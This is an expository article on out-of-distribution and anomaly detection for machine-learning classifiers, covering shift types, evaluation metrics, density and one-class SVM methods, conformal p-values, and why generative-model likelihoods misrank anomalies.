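# Out-of-distribution inputs as anomalies: what it means for an input to lie outside what a model has learned

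## Inputs, training data and the problem a model is meant to solve

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution a machine-learning model was built for, usually the distribution of its training data. Developers tend to assume that the inputs a model receives in use will come from the same source as its training examples. This closed-world assumption often fails in practice, for example when a lens fogs up, a town introduces a new kind of sign, or people upload selfies to a food classifier, a case described in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). OOD detection aims to identify such inputs before anyone acts on the model's answer. Yang and colleagues date the name to 2017, but the subject belongs to the older field of anomaly detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and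 colleagues, 2020) traces that field's first formal definitions to the nineteenth century.

Suppose a carmaker builds a classifier that names the traffic signs on European roads, from a fixed list of forty labels. Now give it four images: a stop sign, a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of the training photographs, a Chinese sign with no European counterpart, and a photograph of a kitchen. For each image the last layer of a typical network computes one number per label, z₁ to z₄₀, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

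p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₄₀))

The classifier outputs the label with the largest share. The formula has no option for "none of these", so the kitchen gets the name of a traffic sign, as the stop sign does, and the share for that name can be large. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) counts it as a serious threat to reliability that a model assigns a familiar label to something unfamiliar and its confidence value gives no reliable warning.

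The classifier may well get the rare sign wrong, but one of its possible labels is correct, and more photographs of that sign would probably help. None of its labels is correct for the kitchen, so getting better at classifying traffic signs would not help.

### Spaces and distributions

The input space is the set of all inputs the model can accept. If the classifier takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, its input space contains 256³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Almost all of these images look like static. The problem space is the tiny part of the input space where the task has a right answer and the carmaker intends the classifier to work. Both conditions are necessary. A Chinese sign has a definite meaning to a driver in Chengdu, but it lies outside the problem space because the carmaker never intended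 the classifier to read it.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples came. Developers don't specify it explicitly and have only a finite sample from it. For images collected by camera cars, it depends on which towns the cars drove through, in which months, and which images people later discarded. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) distinguish the sample from its source by defining two averages of the loss L, the penalty for a wrong answer. The true risk of a classifier f is the average of L over the true distribution. The empirical risk is the average over the n examples in the sample, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). As n grows, the empirical risk approaches the true risk, provided that the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the examples.

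That result is a large part of why people trust test scores, but it concerns averages. A sign that appears in one of every 100,000 images has about a 61% chance of never appearing in a sample of 50,000, and its absence would hardly change the average. The learned distribution, the estimate of the training distribution that a model or detector builds from its sample, could then assign the sign almost no probability even though the training distribution contains it. The intended distribution, which covers the inputs the model ought to handle, is usually broader than the training distribution. For example, it includes snow even if the camera cars drove only in summer.

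A distribution's support is the region where it places any probability. Its density at a point is the probability per unit of volume there, and the value depends on the choice of coordinates. There are several rules for using a distribution to separate normal inputs from anomalies.

Because there are several distributions, calling an input "OOD" is incomplete without naming the reference distribution. A stop sign in snow is OOD relative to a summer training set but ordinary relative to the intended distribution. It is an unrepresented input, meaning one from a part of the problem space that the training data cover thinly or not at all. The rare European sign is also an unrepresented input, while the kitchen photograph is outside the problem space.

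### The regions W, C, M and B

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a set of nested regions. The outermost region, W, holds all the data that the system could meet in the world. W is far smaller than the input space, most of which no camera will ever produce. Inside W is C, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which the developers specify that the system should operate and must argue that it is safe. Inside C is M, the part of the domain that the trained model covers. M has gaps, labelled B, where the model failed to learn something it should have.

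The stop sign falls in M. The rare European sign falls in C but outside M, because the developers had too few pictures of it. The Chinese sign falls outside C. These last two placements come from Hodge and colleagues, who use a sign detector for an autonomous car as their example. Their example for B is a sign that the model never learned because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The kitchen, which is not part of their example, also lies outside C, and it belongs to W only if the car's camera could somehow send such a picture.

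The Chinese sign and the kitchen fall in the same region, which is a little unsatisfying. An engineer could bring the sign into the domain by rewriting the ODD, adding labels and collecting photographs, and the result would still be a traffic-sign classifier, but nobody would extend it to kitchens. Researchers disagree about whether a new class of traffic sign, outside the stated domain, lies inside the problem space. The domain's border also depends on the specification. For a car that must drive itself anywhere, Hodge and colleagues set C equal to W, which puts the same image of the Chinese sign inside the domain.

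Hodge and colleagues describe everything beyond C as OOD with respect to the ODD, and both the thinly covered part of C and the gaps B as OOD with respect to M. Calling B OOD stretches the term, since the training set may contain many pictures of the sign in question. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls such failures in-distribution errors, which is a better name. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct, and this set can overlap the training distribution without matching it. The classifier can fail on an ordinary stop sign and still correctly classify a sign unlike any in its training data. Hodge and colleagues also note that a system may behave safely on an OOD input, but its developers can no longer guarantee that it will.

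In practice, the sets also don't always nest this neatly. An ODD describes circumstances, which in the definition Dario and colleagues quote from EASA, the European aviation regulator, include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. The images in a training set may not respect those restrictions. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic runway images for a system that helps aircraft land, comparing the aircraft's position and attitude in each image with the ranges the ODD allowed. Only 7,868 images, about 64%, were within those ranges. If they had trained on the whole set, M would have extended outside C. They removed the other images first, and they say that keeping the training distribution inside the ODD is a choice, one that fits safety authorities' advice to collect data that represent the domain. A sign classifier trained on pictures from the web could easily have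 the same problem, with Chinese signs inside its training distribution but outside its ODD.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Distributions also change between training and use. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also list causes that have little to do with the scene: a camera that produces blurred images, a software module designed for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit, or a car built for American roads and imported into Britain.

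A semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose true class is not among its labels. Chinese signs with no European counterpart would be an example. A Chinese stop sign, a red octagon with a Chinese character on it, still fits the model's "stop" label, so a stream of such signs would be a covariate shift. As Yang and colleagues note, a semantic shift generally changes p(x) as well, because new classes bring new images.

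Formal definitions of semantic shift differ. Yang and colleagues define it as a change in p(y), the distribution of labels, while Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in p(y|x), the relation between input and label. Hodge and colleagues apply the term to both changes, which they call label shift and concept shift. Taken literally, the p(y) definition would include a district that has more roundabouts than the training data did, even if it contains no new class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training, which avoids this problem and matches what most detectors look for.

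The distinction matters because the two shifts usually call for different behaviour: a classifier should still label inputs correctly under a covariate shift, but give no label under a semantic shift. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as in medical image classification, where a hospital may prefer a model that declines every image unlike its training data, even those with a familiar diagnosis. Strictly speaking, both terms describe a change in a whole stream of inputs. One photograph taken at night does not establish a covariate shift, since the training distribution may have contained a few night scenes, and a detector that judges inputs one at a time can use only that photograph as evidence.

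### Outliers, anomalies and novelties

Several older terms overlap with "OOD", including "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty". Ruff and colleagues use cats to explain the differences. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it is an improbable draw from the distribution of cats. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty because the distribution itself has changed. Ruff and colleagues still call all of these inputs anomalies, because they consider the methods for finding them essentially the same.

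Other papers distinguish between OOD examples, anomalies and novelties differently. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, define OOD detection as finding samples that belong to none of the training classes, such as flowers given to an animal classifier. *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020) treats novelties as new but in-distribution data, which developers add to the model, and OOD examples as data from outside the distribution, which they discard. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reserves "OOD detection" for semantic shift and "anomaly detection" for covariate shift. Salehi and colleagues observe that people use the terms interchangeably.

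The standard for calling an input OOD has also changed. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors built on CLIP, a model trained on a vast collection of images with text that can match an image to class names a user types in. In that line of work, an input is OOD if it fits none of the typed names, regardless of what CLIP was trained on. A picture of a kitchen can therefore be OOD even if the training data included thousands of kitchens.

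### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if the score lies beyond a threshold. The scores below are invented for illustration, and a higher score means a more anomalous input. Anomalies here are defined relative to the intended distribution, so the rare European sign counts as normal.

| Input | Counts as | Score |
|---|---|---|
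| Stop sign | normal | 0.05 |
| Speed limit | normal | 0.10 |
| Give-way sign | normal | 0.15 |
| No-entry sign in shade | normal | 0.20 |
| Chinese warning sign | OOD | 0.30 |
| Speed limit in fog | normal | 0.35 |
| Chinese direction sign | OOD | 0.55 |
| Rare European sign | normal | 0.60 |
| Kitchen | OOD | 0.80 |
| Static from a broken camera | OOD | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags the last four inputs. That gives one false alarm, the rare European sign, and one miss, the Chinese warning sign. A lower threshold would catch the Chinese sign but add a second false alarm, the speed limit in fog. Because each threshold gives a different balance of misses and false alarms, researchers prefer measures that do not depend on the choice of threshold.

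The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, as the threshold moves through all its values. The area equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random normal one, with ties counting half, so one can compute it by counting pairs. The table has six normal and four OOD inputs, which make 24 pairs. The Chinese warning sign scores below two normal inputs and the Chinese direction sign below one, so three pairs are in the wrong order and AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

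FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. (The "false positives" are anomalies accepted as normal, because Yang and colleagues, like many others, count normal inputs as the positive class.) With only six normal inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all six, so the threshold must be 0.60, the score of the rare European sign. Both Chinese signs score below that, so they are accepted too. FPR@95 is therefore 2/4, or 50%, which looks much worse than 0.875. The rare European sign alone accounts for half of that 50%.

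Suppose instead that the training distribution is the reference and the rare sign counts as OOD, while every score in the table stays the same. There are now five in-distribution inputs and five OOD inputs, which make 25 pairs. Only one pair, the Chinese warning sign and the speed limit in fog, is in the wrong order, so AUROC rises to 0.96. The threshold for FPR@95 drops to 0.35, and one OOD input in five gets through, so FPR@95 falls from 50% to 20%.

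## How an estimated distribution separates normal inputs from anomalies

One long-established way to detect anomalies is to estimate the distribution of the training inputs and flag any input that falls where the estimate places little probability. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) proposed a check of this kind for neural networks in industry, where few people could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. The paper identified novel inputs as an important source of errors and tested the procedure on a system that monitors oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil mixed with water or gas. Because the check uses only the input, it can flag an input even when the network is highly confident in its answer.

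The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a sample of normal inputs.
2. Estimate their distribution from the sample.
3. Choose a region that holds most of the estimated distribution's mass (its probability), often 95%.
4. Flag every new input that falls outside the region.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) credits Bishop with the usual method of choosing the region, accepting the points whose density exceeds some threshold λ. The developer lowers λ until the accepted points hold 95% of the probability mass. Accepting 100% would be useless for many distributions. A bell curve, for example, has some density at every number, so the region that holds all of its mass is the entire line, and nothing could fall outside it. A developer who uses such a distribution therefore has to tolerate some false alarms, in which normal inputs are flagged as anomalies.

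In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) modelled the normal states of a system as a sum of bell curves, adding curves during training. They used the model to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording. To have fewer thresholds to pick by hand, they screened new data with the same threshold they had used in training.

### Many regions hold 95%

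Even a perfect estimate of the distribution does not determine which region counts as normal. Suppose the readings of a healthy sensor follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Le Lan and Dinh use this distribution to show that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability mass. The table compares three of these regions on three invented faults: one that scatters readings evenly between −10 and 10, one that adds 2 to every reading, and one that leaves the sensor stuck at 0.

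| Accepted readings | Healthy readings flagged | Scattered readings flagged | Readings flagged when the fault adds 2 | Stuck sensor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1.96 and 1.96 | 5% | 80% | 52% | no |
| Below 1.645 | 5% | 42% | 64% | no |
| All except −0.063 to 0.063 | 5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | yes |

The last region raises no more false alarms than the other two, even though it flags the most common readings and accepts a reading of 50. It is also the only one that detects the stuck sensor. The one-sided region does best against a fault that pushes readings upward. A sample of healthy readings contains no information about which faults will occur, so it gives no reason to prefer one region to another.

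The usual tie-breaker is to take the region with the smallest volume, which on a line means the shortest total length. Here that is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, with a length of 3.92. The other two regions are infinitely long. A density threshold of 0.058 produces the same interval, because the density equals 0.058 at −1.96 and 1.96, is higher everywhere between them and is lower everywhere outside. Removing a piece of this interval while keeping the total probability at 95% means adding a piece from outside, where each unit of length holds less probability, so the added piece must be longer than the one removed.

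This tie-breaker depends on how the anomalies are distributed. If they fall evenly over some range that contains the region, the smallest region contains the fewest of them. If they gather where normal inputs are common, as the stuck sensor's readings do, the detector can miss all of them. Volume, like density, also depends on the coordinates that describe the inputs. Tax and Duin (2001) trace the difficulty to having only one class of data. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a detector trained only on normal inputs has examples on just one side of its boundary, which makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction.

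### A kernel density example

In practice nobody knows the true density, and the method of estimating it can decide whether an input counts as an anomaly. A kernel density estimator places a small bell curve on each training point and averages the curves. With n training points and a bandwidth h, which sets the width of each curve, the estimate at x is

p̂(x) = (1/(n·h)) Σ φ((x − xᵢ)/h), where φ(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π)

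If the training points are 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 and the bandwidth is 0.5, a query at 5 is six bandwidths from the nearest training points, 2 and 8. Those two points each contribute φ(6), about 6 in a billion, and the other four contribute almost nothing. Dividing the sum by n·h = 3 gives a density of about 4 in a billion. The density at x = 1 is 0.17, because the curves centred at 0, 1 and 2 all contribute there. With a bandwidth of 3, the curves from both groups spread across the gap, and the density at the query is 0.056, compared with 0.066 at x = 1.

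The smallest regions that hold 95% of each estimate differ just as much, even though the data are the same. With the narrow bandwidth, the region consists of two intervals, from about −0.7 to 2.7 and from 7.3 to 10.7, so the query is an anomaly. With the wide bandwidth, it is a single interval from about −4.1 to 14.1, so the query is normal. An input at −4 is also normal, even though it is further from any training point than the query is.

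Developers often set the threshold from the scores of actual examples instead of computing the mass of a region. With a bandwidth of 3, the lowest density at any training point is 0.062, at 0 and at 10. A developer who used this as the threshold would flag the query after all, since its density is only 0.056. But the comparison is unfair because each training point's density includes the peak of its own curve, and the query has no curve of its own. If each point's density is estimated from only the other five, the values fall to between 0.048 and 0.053, so the query looks more normal than any point in the sample. This is a good reason to set thresholds with data that the estimator has not used.

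One common way to choose the bandwidth from the data is to leave out each point in turn, compute its density from the remaining points, and use the bandwidth that makes the product of these densities largest. Among bandwidths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, that is 1. The density at the query is then 0.0015, well below the 0.025 threshold for the 95% region, so the query is again an anomaly. I would not rely on this result, because the method judges a bandwidth by how well it predicts points like those in the sample, and none of the six sample points lies in the gap.

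More data would make the density estimate reliable in one dimension, but images have far more dimensions. Dietterich (2021), in lecture slides on anomaly detection, warns that the training data needed for density estimation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives ten cells in one dimension and a million in six. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so almost every cell contains no training data, and the estimator's assumptions determine the density there.

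### Finding a region without a density

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, do not estimate the density, because flagging anomalies requires only a region of normal inputs. They follow the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem than the task requires. A region also has a probability even when the distribution has no density, for example when all the points in a plane lie on a single curve.

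Their method, now known as the one-class support vector machine, represents each input x as a vector Φ(x) in a space with many dimensions. It never has to compute these vectors, only their dot products, which a kernel function supplies:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c)

The kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. All the vectors therefore have length 1, and the dot product of any two is positive, so the training data lie on one patch of a sphere around the origin. The method finds the hyperplane, a flat boundary, that separates this patch from the origin by the widest margin. An input far from all the training data has dot products near 0 with every training vector and falls on the origin's side of the hyperplane.

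A normal sample may contain a few strange points, and the method allows some of them to fall on the wrong side at a cost. With ℓ training points, it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νℓ)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w gives the direction of the boundary, ρ its offset, and ξᵢ the amount by which point i falls short. The user chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that ν is an upper limit on the share of training points left outside the region, provided that ρ is not zero. The solution accepts a new input x when

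Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νℓ). Points with a weight of zero do not affect the decision, so with a small ν the boundary may depend on only a few training points.

As ν approaches 1, the limit on the weights forces them all to be equal. The sum then becomes a kernel density estimate, apart from a constant factor, and the method becomes a density threshold. Like kernel density estimation, the one-class method is sensitive to bandwidth. In a two-dimensional test with ν at 0.5, Schölkopf and colleagues found that a few stray points in one corner hardly affected the boundary. When they reduced the kernel width c from 0.5 to 0.1, the method treated those points as a meaningful part of the data. Reducing ν to 0.1 instead also prevented the method from ignoring them. The method avoids estimating a density, but it still has to choose a region, and they acknowledge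 that many regions usually hold the required share of the data. It selects one that is small in a sense that depends on the kernel.

Detection also depends on what the inputs contain. Schölkopf and colleagues ran their method on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, using a test set known to include badly cut and mislabelled images. They attached each digit's label to its image because a detector that received only the images could not have found the wrong labels. A neatly written 7 labelled "1", for example, is an ordinary image, and only the combination is strange. Most of the twenty inputs that the method ranked as most anomalous were either atypical or mislabelled.

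Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, developed a closely related method that encloses the training data in the smallest possible sphere. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the sphere and the hyperplane give equivalent results with the Gaussian kernel above. Tax and Duin's method can also use known anomalies to tighten the boundary. These examples provide some of the missing evidence about anomalies, but only about the kinds that someone has already collected. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) describes efforts to make both methods less sensitive to outliers in the training data, speed them up, and combine them with features that deep networks learn.

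### Conformal p-values

A region that holds 95% of an estimated distribution may hold much less of the true one, so the developer does not yet know the false alarm rate. Schölkopf and colleagues prove a bound on how often new normal inputs fall outside their region by some margin, but they consider it too early to base specific practical recommendations on the theory. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study a simpler way to get a guarantee, and it works with almost any detector's scores.

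Detection can be treated as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the same distribution as the normal data, and the detector flags the input if the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) describes OOD detection for image classifiers in the same terms, with a threshold that accepts, for example, 95% of normal inputs. An input that passes the test may still be anomalous, because passing only means that its score is not unusual enough to reject the hypothesis.

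To compute a conformal p-value, the developer divides the normal data into two parts. The first part trains the score function s. The second is a calibration set of n inputs that played no part in the training. If a high score means a more anomalous input, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with s(Xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose 4 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as x. Then p(x) = (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. A developer who flags p-values of 0.01 or less would flag x.

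For a normal input, and for any t between 0 and 1, the probability that p(x) ≤ t is at most t. If the new input is normal, it and the calibration inputs are 1,000 draws from the same distribution, so if no scores tie, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from first to last. Its p-value is 0.005 or less only when it ranks among the top five, which happens with probability 5/1,000. This argument does not depend on the number of dimensions, the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with 99 calibration inputs no input, however strange, can get a p-value below 0.01.

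The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The assumption fails when a road-sign detector is calibrated in summer and used in winter, and the detector may then flag far more than 1% of ordinary signs at a threshold of 0.01. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generative design, cites extensions that handle covariate shift. These extensions give more weight to calibration inputs of kinds that have become more common, which requires knowing or estimating how much more common they are.

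Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer normally has just one. With 999 calibration inputs and a threshold of 0.01, about nine calibration sets in ten give a long-run false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, and nearly half of all sets give a rate above 1%. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that are valid for the user's particular calibration set with a probability the user chooses in advance. Using them sometimes lowers the chance of detecting anomalies.

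When anomalies are rare, most flagged inputs can be normal even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 10 of them are anomalies. A p-value threshold of 0.01 will flag about 100 of the normal inputs, so even if it also flags all 10 anomalies, only about 9% of the flagged inputs are anomalies. A p-value of 0.005 therefore does not mean that the input has a 0.5% chance of being normal.

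People who have to investigate each alarm may care more about the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected value of this share at or below a level α that the user chooses. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets, but it can require a lot of calibration data. With 10,000 inputs and α = 10%, flagging only 20 of them requires p-values of 0.0002 or less, and thus at least 4,999 calibration inputs.

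Other ways of combining conformal p-values can fail. Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of many p-values to judge whether a batch is free of anomalies, assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new input looks a little more anomalous. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. They also show how to correct the test.

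These guarantees don't cover the share of anomalies that a detector catches, which depends on the score. A score that ignores the input and returns a random number gives valid p-values, and at a threshold of 0.01 it flags 1% of normal inputs and 1% of anomalies. A sensible score can do worse on a particular fault. For the sensor, scoring a reading by its distance from 0 leads to the same symmetric region as the density threshold. But when the sensor sticks at 0, all 999 calibration readings score at least as high as the faulty one, so its p-value is 1.

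## Why low probability density does not settle whether an input is an anomaly

Bishop's threshold can fail even with good density estimates, although it should work better as the estimates improve if anomalies are inputs with low density. By 2018, neural networks could model the distribution of whole photographs well enough to generate new ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several such models on one set of images and measured the density the models gave to a different set. In several pairings, the models gave the images from the different set higher density than the training images.

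The model they studied most closely was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that converts an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that these lists look like draws from a standard normal distribution. The log density of an image, usually called its log-likelihood, is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of the list z. The second, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space around the image. Researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

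| Glow trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | New FashionMNIST images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | New CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |

The last two figures differ by only 1.075 bits per pixel value, but each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference for a whole image is about 3,300 bits. A typical image of a house number therefore gets about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical image of an animal or vehicle. Flagging low-density images would do worse here than flagging images at random.

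The whole set of house numbers had shifted towards higher density, so a few odd images did not cause this. PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder, which models images through a smaller set of hidden variables, gave the same result. The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently found the same result with CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

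Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, which accounted for the higher density of the house-number images. But when they trained a Glow model whose volume term is the same for every image, the house-number images still had the higher density. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping early would not have helped either, because the gap was present throughout training.

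They partly explained the gap for the constant-volume Glow with a quadratic approximation. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average image, but SVHN's pixel values vary less around it in all three colour channels. The log density curves downwards away from the average, so the set that stays closer to it gets a higher density. To check this, they reduced the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both sets rose. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. They admit that the approximation is crude, but it predicts the gap for any parameter values the constant-volume model could have.

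Newer models still have this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its error at this task, the diffusion loss, approximates a bound on the log-likelihood. Using this loss as the score detected wildlife images from the iNaturalist collection reasonably well but failed badly on close-up images of textures. The model could often restore a noisy texture accurately even though its training set was not a texture collection. This result concerns only one score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* mentions a different detector that compares noisy and denoised feature maps over many steps.

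Li and colleagues also trained flows of different sizes on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images as anomalies. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihood to new faces were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the likelihood on faces improved. A flow that models the normal data better can therefore be worse at detecting anomalies.

### High density and low probability

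A region of high density holds little probability if its volume is tiny, which is common in high dimensions. For example, 1,000 independent readings from a standard normal distribution can be treated as one point in 1,000 dimensions. The density is highest at the origin, where every reading is 0, and falls with the distance r from the origin as exp(−r²/2). But the volume at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹. The probability of a point lying near distance r is proportional to the product of these two terms, which is largest at about r = 31.6. Around 95% of points lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at r = 31.6, but the probability that a point lies within 15.8 of the origin is below 10⁻¹³⁸.

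The region where the points do fall is the typical set. It contains the sequences x₁, …, xₙ whose average log density is close to its expected value:

|−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ) − H| ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy, the expected value of −log p, and ε is a small tolerance. For the 1,000 readings, the condition simplifies to |r²/1,000 − 1| ≤ 2ε. With ε at 0.05, the typical set is a shell between radius 30.0 and radius 33.2. It contains about 97% of the probability and excludes the origin.

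A detector based on typicality flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests batches of images in this way. The test can detect images of house numbers if their density is far above the usual level, but it cannot detect out-of-distribution images whose density is ordinary. A Glow model trained on CelebA gave CIFAR images an average log-density so close to the expected value that the test could not reject them without also rejecting new faces. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder showed less overlap on the same data, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the images.

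Typicality also depends on which property one measures. Li and colleagues compare the distance from the origin with the average of the 1,000 readings, which should be within about 0.06 of 0. The origin has an ordinary average, but its distance of 0 is extremely atypical. A point where every reading equals 1 has a typical distance of exactly √1,000, but its average is more than thirty standard deviations too high. The definition above favours distance only because it relies on the density.

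Choi and colleagues found evidence that typicality is not the whole explanation. They trained five models and scored each image by its average log-likelihood minus the variance of the five log-likelihoods. In a test on simple normal distributions, this score was highest at the origin, just as density is, so it cannot recognise the typical set. Yet it detected images of house numbers with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, and did so better than a score based on typicality. The typicality score measured the distance between an image's latent vector z and a sphere of radius √3,072 (about 55.4), near which a perfect flow would place almost all CIFAR-10 images.

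The new score worked because the five models' estimates differed more for the house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. Averaging alone had not helped Nalisnick and colleagues, so the improvement seems to come from the penalty for these differences. Choi and colleagues also found that Glow gave all the image sets they measured, including CIFAR-10, average radii between 42 and 54. Glow therefore did not place even its own training images where a perfect flow would. This is direct evidence of estimation error, but it does not prove that the error caused the result for house numbers.

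### Density depends on the coordinates

The difficulties with density are not limited to high dimensions. Suppose a factory makes pipes with radii r between 0 and 1 cm, and the density at radius r is 2r, so wide pipes are more common. An inspector could record the radius, the cross-section relative to the widest pipe, which is r², or the relative flow of water at a fixed pressure, which is r⁴. Each of these numbers determines the other two. When an invertible function f converts one set of coordinates into another, the density changes according to

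p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

With a single coordinate, the denominator is the slope of f, so the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

| What the inspector records | Density at r = 0.2 | Density at r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, r | 0.40 | 1.96 |
| Cross-section, r² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flow, r⁴ | 12.5 | 0.52 |

A density threshold that accepts 95% of pipes flags the narrow pipe if the inspector records the radius and the wide one if the inspector records the flow. If the inspector records the cross-sectional area, every pipe has the same density, so a threshold cannot separate them.

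Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound method would not behave like this. Their invariance principle is that the result of anomaly detection, given unlimited data and model capacity, should not change under any continuous, invertible change of representation. Whether the pipe is anomalous should not depend on whether it is described by its radius or its flow, because both carry the same information about it. Classification already meets this standard, because a perfect classifier for photographs in one format has an exact equivalent for the same photographs in another format.

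The cross-section example generalizes, because the cumulative distribution function makes any continuous one-dimensional distribution uniform. For the pipes, this function gives the share narrower than r, which is r². In more dimensions, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does the same for any distribution whose density is positive throughout a convex region. It applies the cumulative distribution function to each coordinate in turn, given the coordinates before it, and spreads the data evenly over a cube. The density in the cube is 1 everywhere, so every point has exactly the average log density and the typicality test fails too. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to give each point any chosen density by changing a single coordinate, which could reverse the ranking of normal inputs and anomalies.

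Glow provides a real example, because a flow is itself an invertible change of coordinates. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had a slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 images in the coordinates z, as one would hope, and a much higher density in pixel coordinates. (Choi and colleagues infer from the high likelihoods that house numbers land closer to the origin, but this follows only if the volume term is constant.)

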